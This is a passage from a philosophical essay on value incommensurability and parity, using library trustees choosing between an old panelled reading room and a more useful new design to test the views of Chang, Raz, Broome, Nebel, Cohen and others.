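If its character score stays at 4, a new room would need more than 12.5 for usefulness to win on every weighting, but the scale stops at 10. The architect therefore cannot achieve this just by making the room more convenient. Even with a 10 for usefulness, the design would need a little under 5.7 for character.

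All this depends on the range of weights that count as reasonable. If no reasonable person could give character a weight above 0.44, R would score higher at every allowed weight and be the better room. If any weight from 0 to 1 were allowed, nothing rated below 9 for character could be better than E, and the trustee could turn down almost every offer. She can't choose the range to suit her conclusion, so she and her colleague have to discuss what the library is for and whether someone who gave the two values equal weight would be misunderstanding it.

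Across the set of weightings, some offers also come closer than others to being better. R beats E for weights from 0.4 to about 0.44, a little over a fifth of the range. With better desks, it beats E up to about 0.47, more than a third of the range. Counting weights this way is crude, but it illustrates an idea developed by Hájek and Rabinowicz, who distinguish potentially infinitely many degrees to which two options can come close to one being better than the other, or to being equally good.

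The calculation does not prove that the rooms are comparable. Every weighting ranks every pair of rooms, so using one already assumes that character and usefulness can be weighed against each other. Rabinowicz allows for incomparability by including cases in which people should neither prefer one option nor be indifferent, but every weighting in a range produces either a preference or indifference.

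Rabinowicz's model also does not settle what parity is. Chang calls it the most detailed model that makes room for parity, but notes that it depends on understanding value in terms of fitting attitudes, which she does not accept. In her view, how two things compare is a separate question from how people should respond to them. Elson describes a rival reading of the same picture, on which conflicting weightings make it indeterminate whether Mozart or Michelangelo is more creative. If that reading is right, "R is better than E" is neither true nor false, whereas the trustee wanted it to be false.

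### Why a range of scores is not enough

A simpler model would give each room a range of scores and ignore the weights that produced it. E would get 6.6 to 7.4 and R would get 6.0 to 7.0. Gert proposed a model of this kind, in which one thing is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

Gert's rule gives the wrong result for the refurbishment of E from the first section, which keeps 9 for character and raises usefulness to 5.5. The refurbished room has the same character as E and is more useful, yet the rule does not count it as better because its scores, which run from 6.9 to 7.6, overlap with E's. As Rabinowicz explains, the ranges allow the value of each item to vary independently, so someone can compare E's 7.4, which assumes a weight of 0.6, with the refurbished room's 6.9, which assumes 0.4. For the same reason, two identical rooms would not count as equally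 good unless their range shrank to a single number.

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) asked whether a different rule for comparing ranges would do better. She assumed, among other things, that "better than" is transitive, that only identical ranges represent equal value, and that one of two options on a par can be improved without becoming better than the other. After excluding rules that made a lower range better, she was left with 46 candidates, and her other assumptions eliminated all but one. On the surviving rule, which she calls the Pareto Interval Rule, A is better than B if both ends of A's range are at least as high as the corresponding ends of B's and the ranges are not identical. A and B are on a par only if one has the higher top and the other the higher bottom. The rule makes E better than R on the trustees' figures, since 7.4 is higher than 7.0 and 6.6 is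 higher than 6.0, even though R beats E when character has a weight of 0.4.

Chang herself rejects the surviving rule because it has an implausible consequence, which she calls pair dictatorship. Under this rule, any three options on a par include two such that anything better than both is also better than the third. This follows because the three options' ranges must be nested. Anything better than both the option with the widest range and the one with the narrowest has a top at least as high as the widest range's and a bottom at least as high as the narrowest's, so it is also better than the option with the middle range.

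Her counterexample uses apple, orange and pineapple juice, which are equally plausible candidates for the tastiest and are on a par. A blend of apple and orange could be better than either of those juices alone without being better than pineapple, which tastes quite different. The same could be true of each of the other blends. If so, no rule for comparing ranges of value can represent parity.

The proof does not apply directly to a set of weightings, because the trustees compare the rooms on one weighting at a time instead of comparing the ends of two ranges. But the juice example is still a problem for the simplest version, which has two values and a single range of weights. In that version the verdict depends only on the scores at the two end weights, and reasoning like Chang's shows that pair dictatorship holds again.

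With three values, it need not hold. Suppose apple juice scores 8 for sweetness, orange 8 for sharpness and pineapple 8 for fragrance, and each scores 4 for the other two qualities. A reasonable drinker may give half the weight to any one quality and a quarter to each of the others. Each juice then scores 6 when its best quality counts most and 5 otherwise, so the three are on a par. A blend of apple and orange that scores 7 for sweetness, 7 for sharpness and 4 for fragrance gets 6.25 when sweetness or sharpness counts most and 5.5 when fragrance does. It beats apple and orange on every weighting, but loses to pineapple on the last. The trustees' table is therefore too simple to represent every case of parity, but they could add a third value, such as quietness, and go on comparing rooms in the same way.

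## Vagueness, ignorance and full comparability as rival explanations

Raz and Chang disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves, but both accept its premises. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* describes the evidence for those premises more cautiously, using Chang's example of someone who compares the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She is reluctant to say that the tea is better, worse or equally good, and she is just as reluctant when the tea is slightly more fragrant. But being reluctant to accept a claim is weaker than judging it false. The small-improvement argument requires the trustees to judge that neither room is better, and they may only be reluctant to say that either one is.

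Some philosophers explain the reluctance without incommensurability. Some hold that it is indeterminate which option is better, others that there is an answer nobody knows, and others that the logic of comparison guarantees a ranking. If any of them is right, the trustee can't defend the old room by saying that neither room is better and that they aren't equally good.

### Vagueness in "better"

In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz (2022), the philosopher John Broome argues that the vagueness of "better" explains the supposed cases of incommensurability. "Bald" is vague in the same way, since some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Broome relies on supervaluation, a theory on which a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true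 if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

The trustees' weights can serve as sharpenings. On the parity reading, each weight on character from 0.4 to 0.6 stood for a preference that a reasonable trustee may have. On the vagueness reading, it stands for a precise meaning that the trustees could give to "better reading room". R is better than E on weights below 4/9 and worse on weights above it, so "R is better" is indeterminate. The grander design is better than E on every weight, so it is definitely better. On each weight, R is better than E, E is better than R, or the two are equally good. It is therefore definitely true that one of these three claims holds, although none of them is definitely true.

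This reading also explains how the small-improvement argument could go wrong. "Neither R nor E is better" is true only at a weight of 4/9, where the rooms tie. "R with a few extra sockets is not better than E" is true only at weights of about 0.451 and above. Each claim is indeterminate and may be tempting, but no weight makes both true, so it is definitely false that both hold.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andersson and Elson also appeal to parsimony. Everyone has to accept that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains these cases, we don't need a further relation such as parity. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness can explain most of the cases' puzzling features, and remarks that the view "has not proven popular". In the 2022 collection, Chang regards vagueness as the least plausible explanation but says that most people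 working on the subject favour it.

Parsimony matters only if vagueness explains the cases as well as its rivals do. Broome has also tried to show that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist.

### The collapsing principle

His argument, first published in the 1990s, depends on what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", it says:

If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

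The idea is that Y has some claim to be better and X has none, which seems enough to make Y better. We can see how this counts against incommensurability by considering a series of designs for the new room, from dreadful to magnificent, each slightly better than the last.

1. E is definitely better than the worst design, and the best design is definitely better than E.
2. Suppose that the designs in the middle are incommensurable with E, so that definitely neither is better and they are not equally good.
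3. Because "better" is vague, there is no sharp point at which designs begin to be better than E. Just above the middle zone there is a design, D, for which it is indeterminate whether it is better than E.
4. E is definitely not better than the designs in the middle, and D is better than they are. So E is definitely not better than D.
5. By the collapsing principle, D is definitely better than E.
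6. This contradicts step 3, which made D a borderline case.

Broome concludes that the supposition in step 2 is false. If the middle zone consists only of vagueness and D lies within that zone, it may also be indeterminate whether E is better than D. The principle then does not apply, and there is no contradiction.

Carlson called the collapsing principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Elson's counterexample in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* later persuaded Broome. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries, and size makes no further difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it isn't definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which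 requires France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large.

Broome replies that Elson's preference is contrived and that the example involves no incommensurability, since any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is equally good. *The case for comparability* by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) gives a counterexample to the principle with an ordinary comparative, "heavier". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. Only part of the crown would then belong to the statue, which is wrong. The vagueness here concerns what counts as the statue, so one could restrict the principle to cases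 in which the comparative itself is vague, but that would not deal with Elson's holidays.

Elson's example does not refute a weaker principle, which implies only that Y is definitely at least as good as X. The principle's defenders have shown that it would still exclude incommensurability, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it once the original principle has failed.

In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden objects that the argument begs the question. He targets reasoning that resembles the Strong Pareto principle, on which one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse". Hedden calls the result Super-Strong Pareto and points out that, if parity is possible, it ranks some outcomes in a circle, each better than the next. This can happen if, for example, careers in law and music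 are on a par for both Ann and Ben, and a small pay rise in either career would not change this.

| Plan | Ann's career | Ben's career |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a pay rise | Music |
| 2 | Law | Law with a pay rise |
| 3 | Music with a pay rise | Law |
| 4 | Music | Music with a pay rise |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 for Ann and not worse for Ben, and plan 2 is better than plan 3 for Ben and not worse for Ann. Super-Strong Pareto therefore ranks plan 1 above plan 2 and plan 2 above plan 3. It also ranks plan 3 above plan 4 and plan 4 above plan 1, so the ranking is cyclic. Hedden and Muñoz (2023) make the related complaint that the "No Objection Argument" for Strong Pareto justifies too strong a principle.

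The collapsing principle seems to rely on similar reasoning, because it lets an advantage on one side decide a comparison whenever there is nothing definite on the other. People who believe in parity deny that a slight advantage always decides a comparison. Hedden thinks Super-Strong Pareto amounts to the claim they deny, so an argument that relies on such reasoning assumes what it should prove.

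Vagueness and incommensurability may also be compatible. *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, by Rabinowicz, casts doubt on Broome's view that one excludes the other, and the trustees' figures illustrate how both could be present. Suppose weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are definitely reasonable and 0.65 is a borderline case. R is definitely on a par with E, since each scores higher than the other at some definitely reasonable weight. The grander design scores higher than E at 0.6 but lower at 0.65, by 7.4 to 7.6, so it is indeterminate whether it is better. E is definitely not better than the grander design, which scores much higher at 0.4. This combination does not look incoherent, although the collapsing principle rules it out.

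Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, and gives another argument. As designs improve, they seem to get closer to being better than E. Vagueness can explain this, because R is better than E on more sharpenings as its design improves, whereas designs in a zone of incommensurability are all equally "not better". But Hájek and Rabinowicz derive degrees from permissible preference orderings, so believers in parity can explain it too. Broome admits that other explanations are possible, though he thinks they need more assumptions. His arguments somewhat support the vagueness view but do not rule out incommensurability.

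If the view is right, the trustee can no longer say that "R is better" is false, nor can her colleague say that it is true. Broome assumes that when betterness settles a choice between two options, a person ought to choose an option if and only if it is better than the other. So the trustees ought to build R on the weights that favour it, and keep the old room on those that favour E. Refusing R is therefore neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong, and neither is building it. Broome also thinks permissibility comes in degrees, so better desks would make the refusal less permissible. Under parity, by contrast, the trustee could refuse the improved design as freely as the original.

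### Ignorance of which room is better

In *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, Forrester (2022) thinks that all goods are commensurable and that some seem incommensurable only because of our ignorance. He draws on epistemicism about vagueness, which holds that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, though nobody can know what it is. On this view, "R is better than E" would likewise be true or false even if the trustees could never find out which.

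Part of Forrester's case for full comparability is that it leaves less unexplained. On his view, as the architect's designs improve, they go from worse than E to better at a single boundary. His opponents need a zone between worse and better, with a boundary at each end. Forrester thinks neither side can explain why its boundaries fall where they do, but that two unexplained boundaries are worse than one. A defender of vagueness might answer that the way people use "better" fixes the boundaries. Forrester objects that a change in usage could then make one career better than another when the two had been incommensurable, which he finds implausible.

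Chang's coffee drinker is a difficult case for the epistemicist, because it seems odd that she could taste both drinks and still not know which tastes better to her. The epistemicist can reply that people are not perfect judges even of their own sensations. But such ignorance is easier to accept in the case of a reading room, whose value depends partly on readers the trustees have never met.

If Forrester is right, only one weight is correct. R would be the better room if that weight were 0.43, and E would be if it were 0.46. A trustee who thinks the correct weight is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 should give R about a 22 per cent chance of being better. The extra sockets raise that to 25 per cent and the better desks to 37 per cent. This would explain why a small improvement doesn't seem to settle which room is better, since it hardly changes the odds.

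The refusal then depends on evidence. On these figures the trustee should vote for E because it is probably better, but a colleague with good reason to think the weight is close to 0.4 should vote for R. The trustee should also be willing to change her mind, for example if she learns that many readers leave because they can't plug in a laptop.

She can also argue from caution. The trustees could keep E now and build R later, but they could not recover the original panelling after demolishing it. This gives them a reason to wait if they expect to learn something useful, but much less reason if no investigation could remove the remaining uncertainty, as epistemicists believe about borderline cases.

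### The logic of comparatives

Other philosophers argue that there must be a ranking, whether or not anyone can discover it. Dorr and colleagues report that Regan defends this for "good" in G. E. Moore's sense by appealing to the requirements of practical reason. Their own principle, which they call Comparability, applies to every comparative expression in natural language. If two things can each be assessed for some quality F, then one of them is at least as F as the other. Because of this condition, the principle doesn't require the number five and a song to be ranked by how blue they are.

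Their main argument starts from inferences like these:

- The new room isn't as good as the old one. So the old one is better.
- The new room is no better than the old one. So the old one is at least as good.
- The new room is no less attractive than the old one. So it is at least as attractive.

Such inferences sound valid for any adjective, even an invented one. But if E and R are incommensurable, R is not as good as E, yet E is not better than R. It would also be true that the new room isn't as good as the old one and the old one isn't as good as the new one, which sounds like a contradiction. Dorr and colleagues argue that Comparability best explains why these inferences seem valid, though they don't claim that every inference that seems valid is valid.

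A defender of incommensurability might offer another explanation, that people may be reading "equally good" into the premise because "no better than" often suggests it. Dorr and colleagues reply that the inference "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, so it isn't worse" would then sound just as valid, but it doesn't.

Some comparisons do seem to violate the principle. *The Lord of the Rings* is more entertaining than Derek Parfit's philosophy book *Reasons and Persons*, but Parfit's book is more edifying, so neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Perhaps "better reading room" similarly combines separate comparisons of character and usefulness. Dorr and colleagues deny that "at least as edifying and entertaining" is a genuine comparative, because such phrases also break rules that their opponents accept. The analogy would not suit the trustees anyway, because if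 "better" meant "better in character and better in usefulness", the refurbishment that makes E more useful without changing its character would not make it better.

They also object to Rabinowicz's definition of "better", on which one option is better than another only if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Consider a design rated 6 for character and 9.5 for usefulness. It ties with E at a weight of 0.6 and scores higher at every lower weight in the range. The trustees are therefore rationally required to prefer the design or be indifferent, so on Rabinowicz's account it is at least as good as E. E is not at least as good as the design, because some reasonable trustees prefer the design. By the ordinary logic of comparatives, the design should then be better, but on Rabinowicz's definition it isn't, because indifference is also permissible. The trustees could fix the calculation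 by calling a room better if it scores higher on some reasonable weights and lower on none, but they would have to give up his idea that "better" means that preference is required.

Other arguments for Comparability rely on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. If E were a good reading room and R were not, E would have to be better, however different their merits. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to these arguments and concludes that value incomparability remains possible. The reply concerns Strong Monotonicity, so the inferences about "as good as" and "no better than" still need an explanation.

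Comparability also has controversial consequences, and Dorr and colleagues acknowledge in a companion paper that people who reject those consequences may treat them as further reasons to reject the principle. *Pareto for the People* (Lederman 2025) presents a different kind of challenge, based on joint work with Jeremy Goodman. Lederman and Goodman argue from an interpretation of moral impartiality that there could be two situations neither of which is at least as good as the other. Their assumptions allow a complete ranking of individual levels of well-being, so the argument doesn't depend on cases like law and music. If they are right, Comparability fails for at least one comparative, although it is supposed to hold for all of them.

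The linguistic argument is hard to dismiss, because anyone who rejects Comparability has to explain why such ordinary inferences mislead people. But even if it succeeds, it does not show that R is better, because Comparability implies only that one of the rooms is at least as good as the other. Dorr and colleagues think it can still be vague which one. They assume that every claim is either true or not, even when it is vague. For philosophers who reject that assumption, they suggest a conditional version, on which if one thing is not at least as F as another, the other is at least as F as it. The trustee could then no longer argue that the rooms are incommensurable, but she could still argue that E is better or equally good, or that nobody is in a position to say that R is better.

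### Keeping something when the replacement is better

Comparability also leaves open whether people should always accept a better replacement. Nebel, one of its defenders, thinks there is reason to preserve some valuable things even when something better could replace them. Cohen defended refusing a replacement even when one accepts that it is better, so Nebel's co-authored case against incommensurability is no objection to that kind of refusal.

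Nebel does not accept Cohen's version, partly because of what it implies about restoring things. Suppose scholars have a valuable forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could recover the original by destroying the forgery. Cohen's principle gives them a reason to keep the forgery because it exists, but none to recover the original. Nebel thinks their loyalty should be to Aristotle's book. His own conservatism covers valuable things whose lives can go well or badly, and rests on concern for their good. It would give someone a reason not to replace a friend, but it doesn't obviously apply to a reading room, for which nothing is good or bad. The trustee who wants to keep E even if R is better would need Cohen's reason or one based on her attachment to the room.

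That kind of reason is available on every view in the table, so the last column lists only what each view itself adds.

| View | Status of "R is better than E" | What can justify refusing R |
|---|---|---|
| Raz: the rooms are incommensurable | False | R is not better, so the trustees may choose either room |
| Chang: the rooms are on a par | False | R is not better, though a good enough design could be |
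| Vagueness | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | R is not definitely better, but refusing it is only borderline permissible |
| Ignorance | True or false, but nobody knows which | Evidence that E is at least as good, or caution about an irreversible loss |
| Full comparability | True unless E is at least as good, though this may be vague or unknown | An argument that E is at least as good, or the considerations about vagueness or ignorance above |

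## Whether "not better" is a reason to keep what exists

Suppose the trustee persuades her colleagues that E and R are incommensurable. Then neither is better than the other, so her colleagues can't insist on building R and she can't insist on keeping E. Her reasoning shows that neither keeping the old room nor demolishing it would be a mistake.

Boot calls a choice rationally required if the chosen option is better than the alternative, rationally indifferent if the two are equally good, and rationally permissible if the chosen option is not worse. If the rooms are incommensurable, either choice is rationally permissible and neither is required. The choice is not rationally indifferent either, because a great deal depends on which room the library ends up with. To show that her choice is required, not just permissible, the trustee needs a further premise that distinguishes between the two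 rooms.

### What it takes to justify a choice

Some philosophers would deny her even the permission. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls optimization, a person can justify choosing an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Neither room is at least as good as the other, so the trustees cannot justify building R or keeping E. In the same way, a donkey that could not rank two haystacks and held out for the best one would starve. A vote to keep E needs as much justification as a vote to build R, even though keeping E feels like making no choice.

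Amartya Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning about a choice can properly end with a maximal option, which is one that the chooser does not judge to be worse than any other available, even if no best option has been found. Raz held a similar view. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond Rationalism*, quotes his claim that people ordinarily find "more than one response supported by reasons", with none supported more than the rest. Times Higher Education's *Charity or char*, a review of Raz, gives the example of someone who has had a modest pay rise and could either give more to charity or employ a cleaner. She can work out by reasoning that both options are eligible, and after that she simply has to decide.

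If Sen and Raz are right, the trustee may vote for E, but only if nothing the architect offers is better than E. The refurbishment that keeps E's character and raises its usefulness to 5.5 is better than E as it stands. Once that is available, leaving E alone is no longer maximal, and the trustees have to choose between the refurbished room and R, which still scores a tenth of a point higher when character has a weight of 0.4.

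Chang holds a view called comparativism, on which a choice must rest on some positive comparison. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) matches each relation between two options with a response. People choose the better option, and if the two are equally good, they may toss a coin. If the options are incomparable, people can only plump for one, which she regards as an arbitrary act outside rational agency. On her view, the trustee could justify keeping E if the rooms are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

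Chang's reason is that "not worse" can be true in two ways. E may be not worse than R because someone has compared the rooms and found them on a par, or because the rooms cannot be compared. She thinks only a real comparison can support a choice. Elsewhere in the paper she mentions the number four and fried eggs, which cannot sensibly be compared for tastiness. The number four is therefore not less tasty than a fried egg, but that is a poor reason to choose it.

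Boot finds the distinction hard to apply to choices like the trustees'. Even if the rooms are incomparable overall, the trustee knows that E is better in character, R is better in usefulness, and neither is worse overall. It is unclear why a choice based on these considerations should be permissible if the rooms are on a par but impermissible if they are incomparable. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, likewise argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified, on grounds he thinks comparativists can accept. He adds that many people would be unwilling to accept a fourth relation such as parity, because it means giving up the transitivity of "at least as good as".

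| Account of justified choice | If E and R are on a par | If E and R are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization: at least as good as every alternative | The trustees can justify neither room | The trustees can justify neither room |
| Maximization: not worse than any alternative | They can justify either | They can justify either |
| Comparativism: supported by a positive comparison | They can justify either | They can justify neither |

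E and R have the same status in every row. Satisficers think an option need only be good enough, so they would let the trustee keep E even if R were better. But R is presumably good enough too.

### Destroying and leaving alone

Building R means destroying E, but keeping E destroys nothing because R does not exist yet. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* acknowledges the intuition that people have stronger reason to preserve some valuable things, especially historically significant ones, than to create others.

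Critics may attribute this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm people do more harshly than equal harm they allow. Nebel discusses a case in which the tendency seems justified. Two strangers are drowning, and I could save both by taking a lifebuoy from my mother, who would then drown. Taking it seems wrong, even though one more person would survive. But that case involves killing a person, and specifically my mother, whereas a reading room has no claim against being demolished.

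The distinction between acting and leaving alone also doesn't reliably protect what exists. If damp were rotting the panelling and only major works could save it, leaving E alone would mean losing it. So the trustee's premise has to be about the loss of valuable things, whether through action or neglect.

She could weigh the loss against whatever R offers. That would help only if the loss were large enough, which the trustees can calculate in the same way as for Cohen's reason below. Or she could propose that nobody may destroy a valuable thing unless its replacement is better. R is not better, so the trustees may not build it, and nobody has to measure anything. This condition also favours E simply as an existing thing of value, whether or not anyone chose it.

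The condition is very demanding. A gardener who digs up healthy tulips to plant roses does nothing wrong, even if the two beds are on a par. The trustee might restrict the condition to things that nobody could restore, such as old panelling. But then the reason to keep the room is its history or rarity, which the 9 for character may already include. The condition is also very close to what she set out to prove, so a colleague who doubts that "not better" is a reason to keep E will doubt the condition too.

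### What past choices add

Chang thinks people can create reasons by committing themselves. Many reasons come from facts outside the will, such as the fact that an apple pie is delicious, and she calls these given reasons. When given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can commit herself to some feature of one of them, as people do to a spouse or a cause. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. She then has a will-based reason to become a philosopher, and this may give her most reason, all things considered, to do so.

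Chang's argument for this starts from the claim that committing oneself involves willing something to be a reason, which is more than believing, wanting or planning something. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, as stipulating the meaning of a word does. She finds it implausible that the act of will only triggers a reason that already existed, as a promise triggers an existing reason to do what one has promised.

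If Chang is right, a trustee who has committed herself to E's panelling may have most reason to keep it. But a colleague can commit himself to R's daylight and sockets in the same way, even though R is only a set of drawings, since people often commit themselves to things that haven't been built. Nobody has to commit, either, because Chang holds that it is also rational to drift into an option because it is the easiest or will please one's parents.

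Commitments of this kind are not binding either. A person can drop one at any moment if she finds she can no longer put herself behind it. The trustee therefore has her will-based reason only while she stays committed, and she can't accuse a colleague of inconsistency for giving up an earlier devotion to E. And if the board inherited the room from people who died a century ago, it may be that no current member ever chose it.

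The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects other reasons for sticking with a choice. Philosophers have offered them in reply to the worry that someone who switches freely between incommensurable careers could end up worse off. Succeeding in a career takes continued engagement, and constantly changing careers is rather like not choosing one. Success may also require a person to adopt a favourable attitude to what her career offers, a point for which the entry cites Hsieh. By the time a musician gets an offer from a law firm, the considerations that favour law may no longer apply to her as they once did.

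These points apply better to a career than to a reading room. The panelling does not depend on the trustees' devotion to it, and replacing a room once in a hundred years is not constant switching. Even with careers, it is easy to overstate the importance of a change of attitude. Nebel distinguishes the benefits of having a preference from the merits of the thing preferred. A short child may be happier if he stops wanting to be the world's best basketball player, but this does not make the life he learns to prefer a better one. Nebel also considers Dale Dorsey's example of Erin, who failed as a dancer, became a painter and brought herself to prefer painting. If she discovered that she could now succeed as a dancer, she would have some reason to keep painting, because she would otherwise lose her conception of herself as a painter, but Nebel thinks this reason may be very weak.

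Broome argues from consistency for sticking with a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone who chooses law over a good career in music has also chosen it over any worse career in music. If one of those turns up later, she has already decided against it. She can change her mind, but then she must disown her earlier choice. Suppose that last year the trustees kept E when they could have had R with extra sockets. If they now accept R without the extra sockets, they must disown last year's vote. This reason for keeping E doesn't apply to a board that has never turned down a better version of R.

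All these reasons favour what someone has chosen, so they would protect R as soon as the trustees had committed to it, but not an old room that nobody had ever chosen. Quigley's account depends on attachment rather than choice. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking those attachments is painful. E has readers who have sat there for decades, and R cannot have any yet. This gives the trustee a reason to favour E over R, but the reason would lapse if the readers stopped coming, and it would not support keeping a forgotten room with the same panelling.

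### From pluralism to tradition

Other philosophers have argued that when incommensurable values conflict, people should look to tradition. Their starting point is the value pluralism of Isaiah Berlin, who thought that fundamental human values are many, often in conflict and sometimes incommensurable. Crowder (2006), in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, sets out an argument that the political philosophers John Gray and John Kekes built on this idea:

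1. When incommensurable goods conflict, there is no single ranking of them that is correct everywhere.
2. Universal principles such as human rights cannot settle the conflict, because they already put some values ahead of others.
3. People can therefore choose rationally only by relying on a conception of the good life that their own tradition accepts.
4. So pluralists should respect local tradition.

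In Gray's words, people judge the importance of conflicting goods by "their role in a specific way of life".

Suppose the library has always put the dignity of scholarship first, and this tradition rules out any weight on character below 0.5. E beats R at every remaining weight, so E is the better room for this library. The trustee gets the result she wants, but incommensurability is no longer the reason for it.

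Tradition may also favour the replacement. If every generation of trustees has pulled down the reading room to build a lighter one, and E replaced an older hall, then respect for tradition is a reason to build R. The argument supports whatever a tradition ranks highly, which may not be what exists or what the present trustees have chosen.

Crowder doubts that pluralists have to rely on local tradition. He agrees that context can help people choose between incommensurable goods, but the relevant context may be much wider than a local way of life. Raz, for example, appealed to the conditions of modern industrial society to argue that anyone living in it needs personal autonomy for a good life. The trustees could look beyond their own library to what readers need now.

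Pluralism also gives grounds for criticising traditions. If many goods are genuine, a tradition that suppresses most of them is missing something. Gray thought whole cultures were incommensurable and that nobody could rank them, but Crowder (1998), in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, objected that the incommensurability of cultures does not follow from the incommensurability of particular values.

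Crowder's remaining objection applies most directly to the trustees. If there are many reasonable ways to rank conflicting goods, citing one's own tradition will not answer someone who reasonably ranks them differently. Such disagreements also arise within traditions, and even within one person. The trustee could cite the scholars who paid for the panelling, and her colleague could cite the founder's wish to bring books to as many people as possible. Gray later made a similar concession, that rival traditions can conflict.

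### The status quo as a reference point

Examples such as the series of lives that runs from torture to mosquito bites led Temkin to the view that how good an outcome is depends on what one compares it with. Every available outcome might then be worse than some other, so people could not choose by looking for one that nothing beats. In response, Nebel suggests that people compare each alternative with a single reference point. The status quo is a natural choice because someone deciding what to do is considering departures from where she already is.

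Nebel applies this to Temkin's example of a committee filling a vacancy. Every applicant would be better than leaving the post empty. The committee should appoint the one who improves most on the empty post, even if another applicant is better in a direct comparison.

In that example, the status quo is the one option the committee is sure to reject. Using an option as a reference point gives it no advantage. When the trustees compare R with E, they still find R neither better nor worse, and Nebel's proposal includes no rule for what to do next. They would have to add that the reference point should be chosen whenever nothing is better, which is the claim the trustee needs to establish.

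If she relied on Temkin's examples, she would also have to give up the small-improvement argument, which depends on transitivity. Nebel says only that his proposal is worth considering, and he allows that people may also have good reason to compare the alternatives with one another.

Nebel doesn't think that being the status quo is itself a reason for anything. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any accidents, confusion or expense. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left just because everyone drives there now. Yet Samuelson and Zeckhauser, whose research Nebel cites, found that people choosing the colour of a new car tended to prefer whichever colour had arbitrarily become the status quo. The trustee should bear this in mind if she still leans towards E after agreeing that neither room is better.

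### Whether Cohen's reason could break the deadlock

Cohen's conservatism, unlike an appeal to past choices, favours E because E is an existing thing of value. This may seem to be what the trustee needs. Cohen asked people to keep valuable things even when a replacement would be better, which is a lot to ask. If neither room is better, even a slight reason to keep E would seem to be enough, as it would be if the rooms were equally good.

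R and E are not equally good, since a few extra sockets would not make R better than E, and a small improvement to E would not make it better than R.

The trustees can calculate how large the bonus would have to be. Bader's test compares the replacement's lead with the extra value of the existing thing. When two rooms are on a par, that lead depends on the weighting. R's lead is largest, at 0.4 points, when character has a weight of 0.4, so E needs a bonus of more than 0.4 points to win on every reasonable weighting. A bonus of 0.5 is enough, but a bonus of 0.2 only increases the share of the range on which E wins from just under eight-tenths to nearly nine-tenths.

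Incommensurability does not make it easier to show that the trustees must keep E, because Cohen's reason would have needed to be just as strong if the original score had been right and R really were better by 0.4. It does help to show that they may keep E when the bonus is smaller than 0.4. With a bonus of 0.2, for example, they may keep E if every weight on character from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, but if 0.4 were the only reasonable weight, R would still be ahead and they would have to build it.

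A wider range of reasonable weights makes it easier to deny that R is better but harder to show that the trustees must keep E. If a reasonable trustee could give character a weight of only 0.3, R would lead by 1.3 at that weight, and the bonus would have to exceed 1.3 to require keeping E. People may also reasonably disagree about the size of the bonus, which Cohen declined to specify. If it could be as low as 0.1, a trustee who chose that figure and gave character a weight of 0.4 would still rank R first, and the rooms would remain on a par.

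Less controversial reasons for leaving things alone have the same problem. Nebel lists the burden of changing over, uncertainty about the alternative and the effort of deliberating. Closing the library for three months counts against R, but it does not settle the vote if the trustees think it takes only 0.2 points off R's score. Nebel also suggests that acting rightly can make an outcome better, so rightly preserving something might decide the matter when the other considerations are tied or nearly tied. E and R are not nearly tied in that sense, because R ranges from 0.4 points ahead of E to 1.4 points behind.

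A defender of Cohen might reply that the trustees should leave his reason out of the scores. They would compare the rooms for character and usefulness, and ask which one already exists only if neither is better. Chang's will-based reasons likewise apply after the given reasons have left two options on a par, so a commitment can decide between them without outweighing R's lead on the weighting most favorable to R.

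The reply faces an objection that Chang makes to Raz. Raz thought that even if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang argues that if wanting the pear was already relevant to the choice, Raz counted it when he concluded that the fruits are incomparable, and is now counting it again. If it wasn't already relevant, he has changed the choice to one in which it is, and in that choice the pear may be better.

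A similar question arises about E's existence. If it affects which room the trustees should have, they should include it in the comparison from the start, and it will be decisive only if it is worth more than 0.4. If it does not matter at that stage, anyone who counts it afterwards has to explain why. Chang can explain this for commitments, because a person makes a commitment after finding that the given reasons do not settle the choice, whereas the trustees knew that E existed before they began. Cohen did not treat existence as a mere tiebreaker either, because he thought it could justify giving up a real gain in value.

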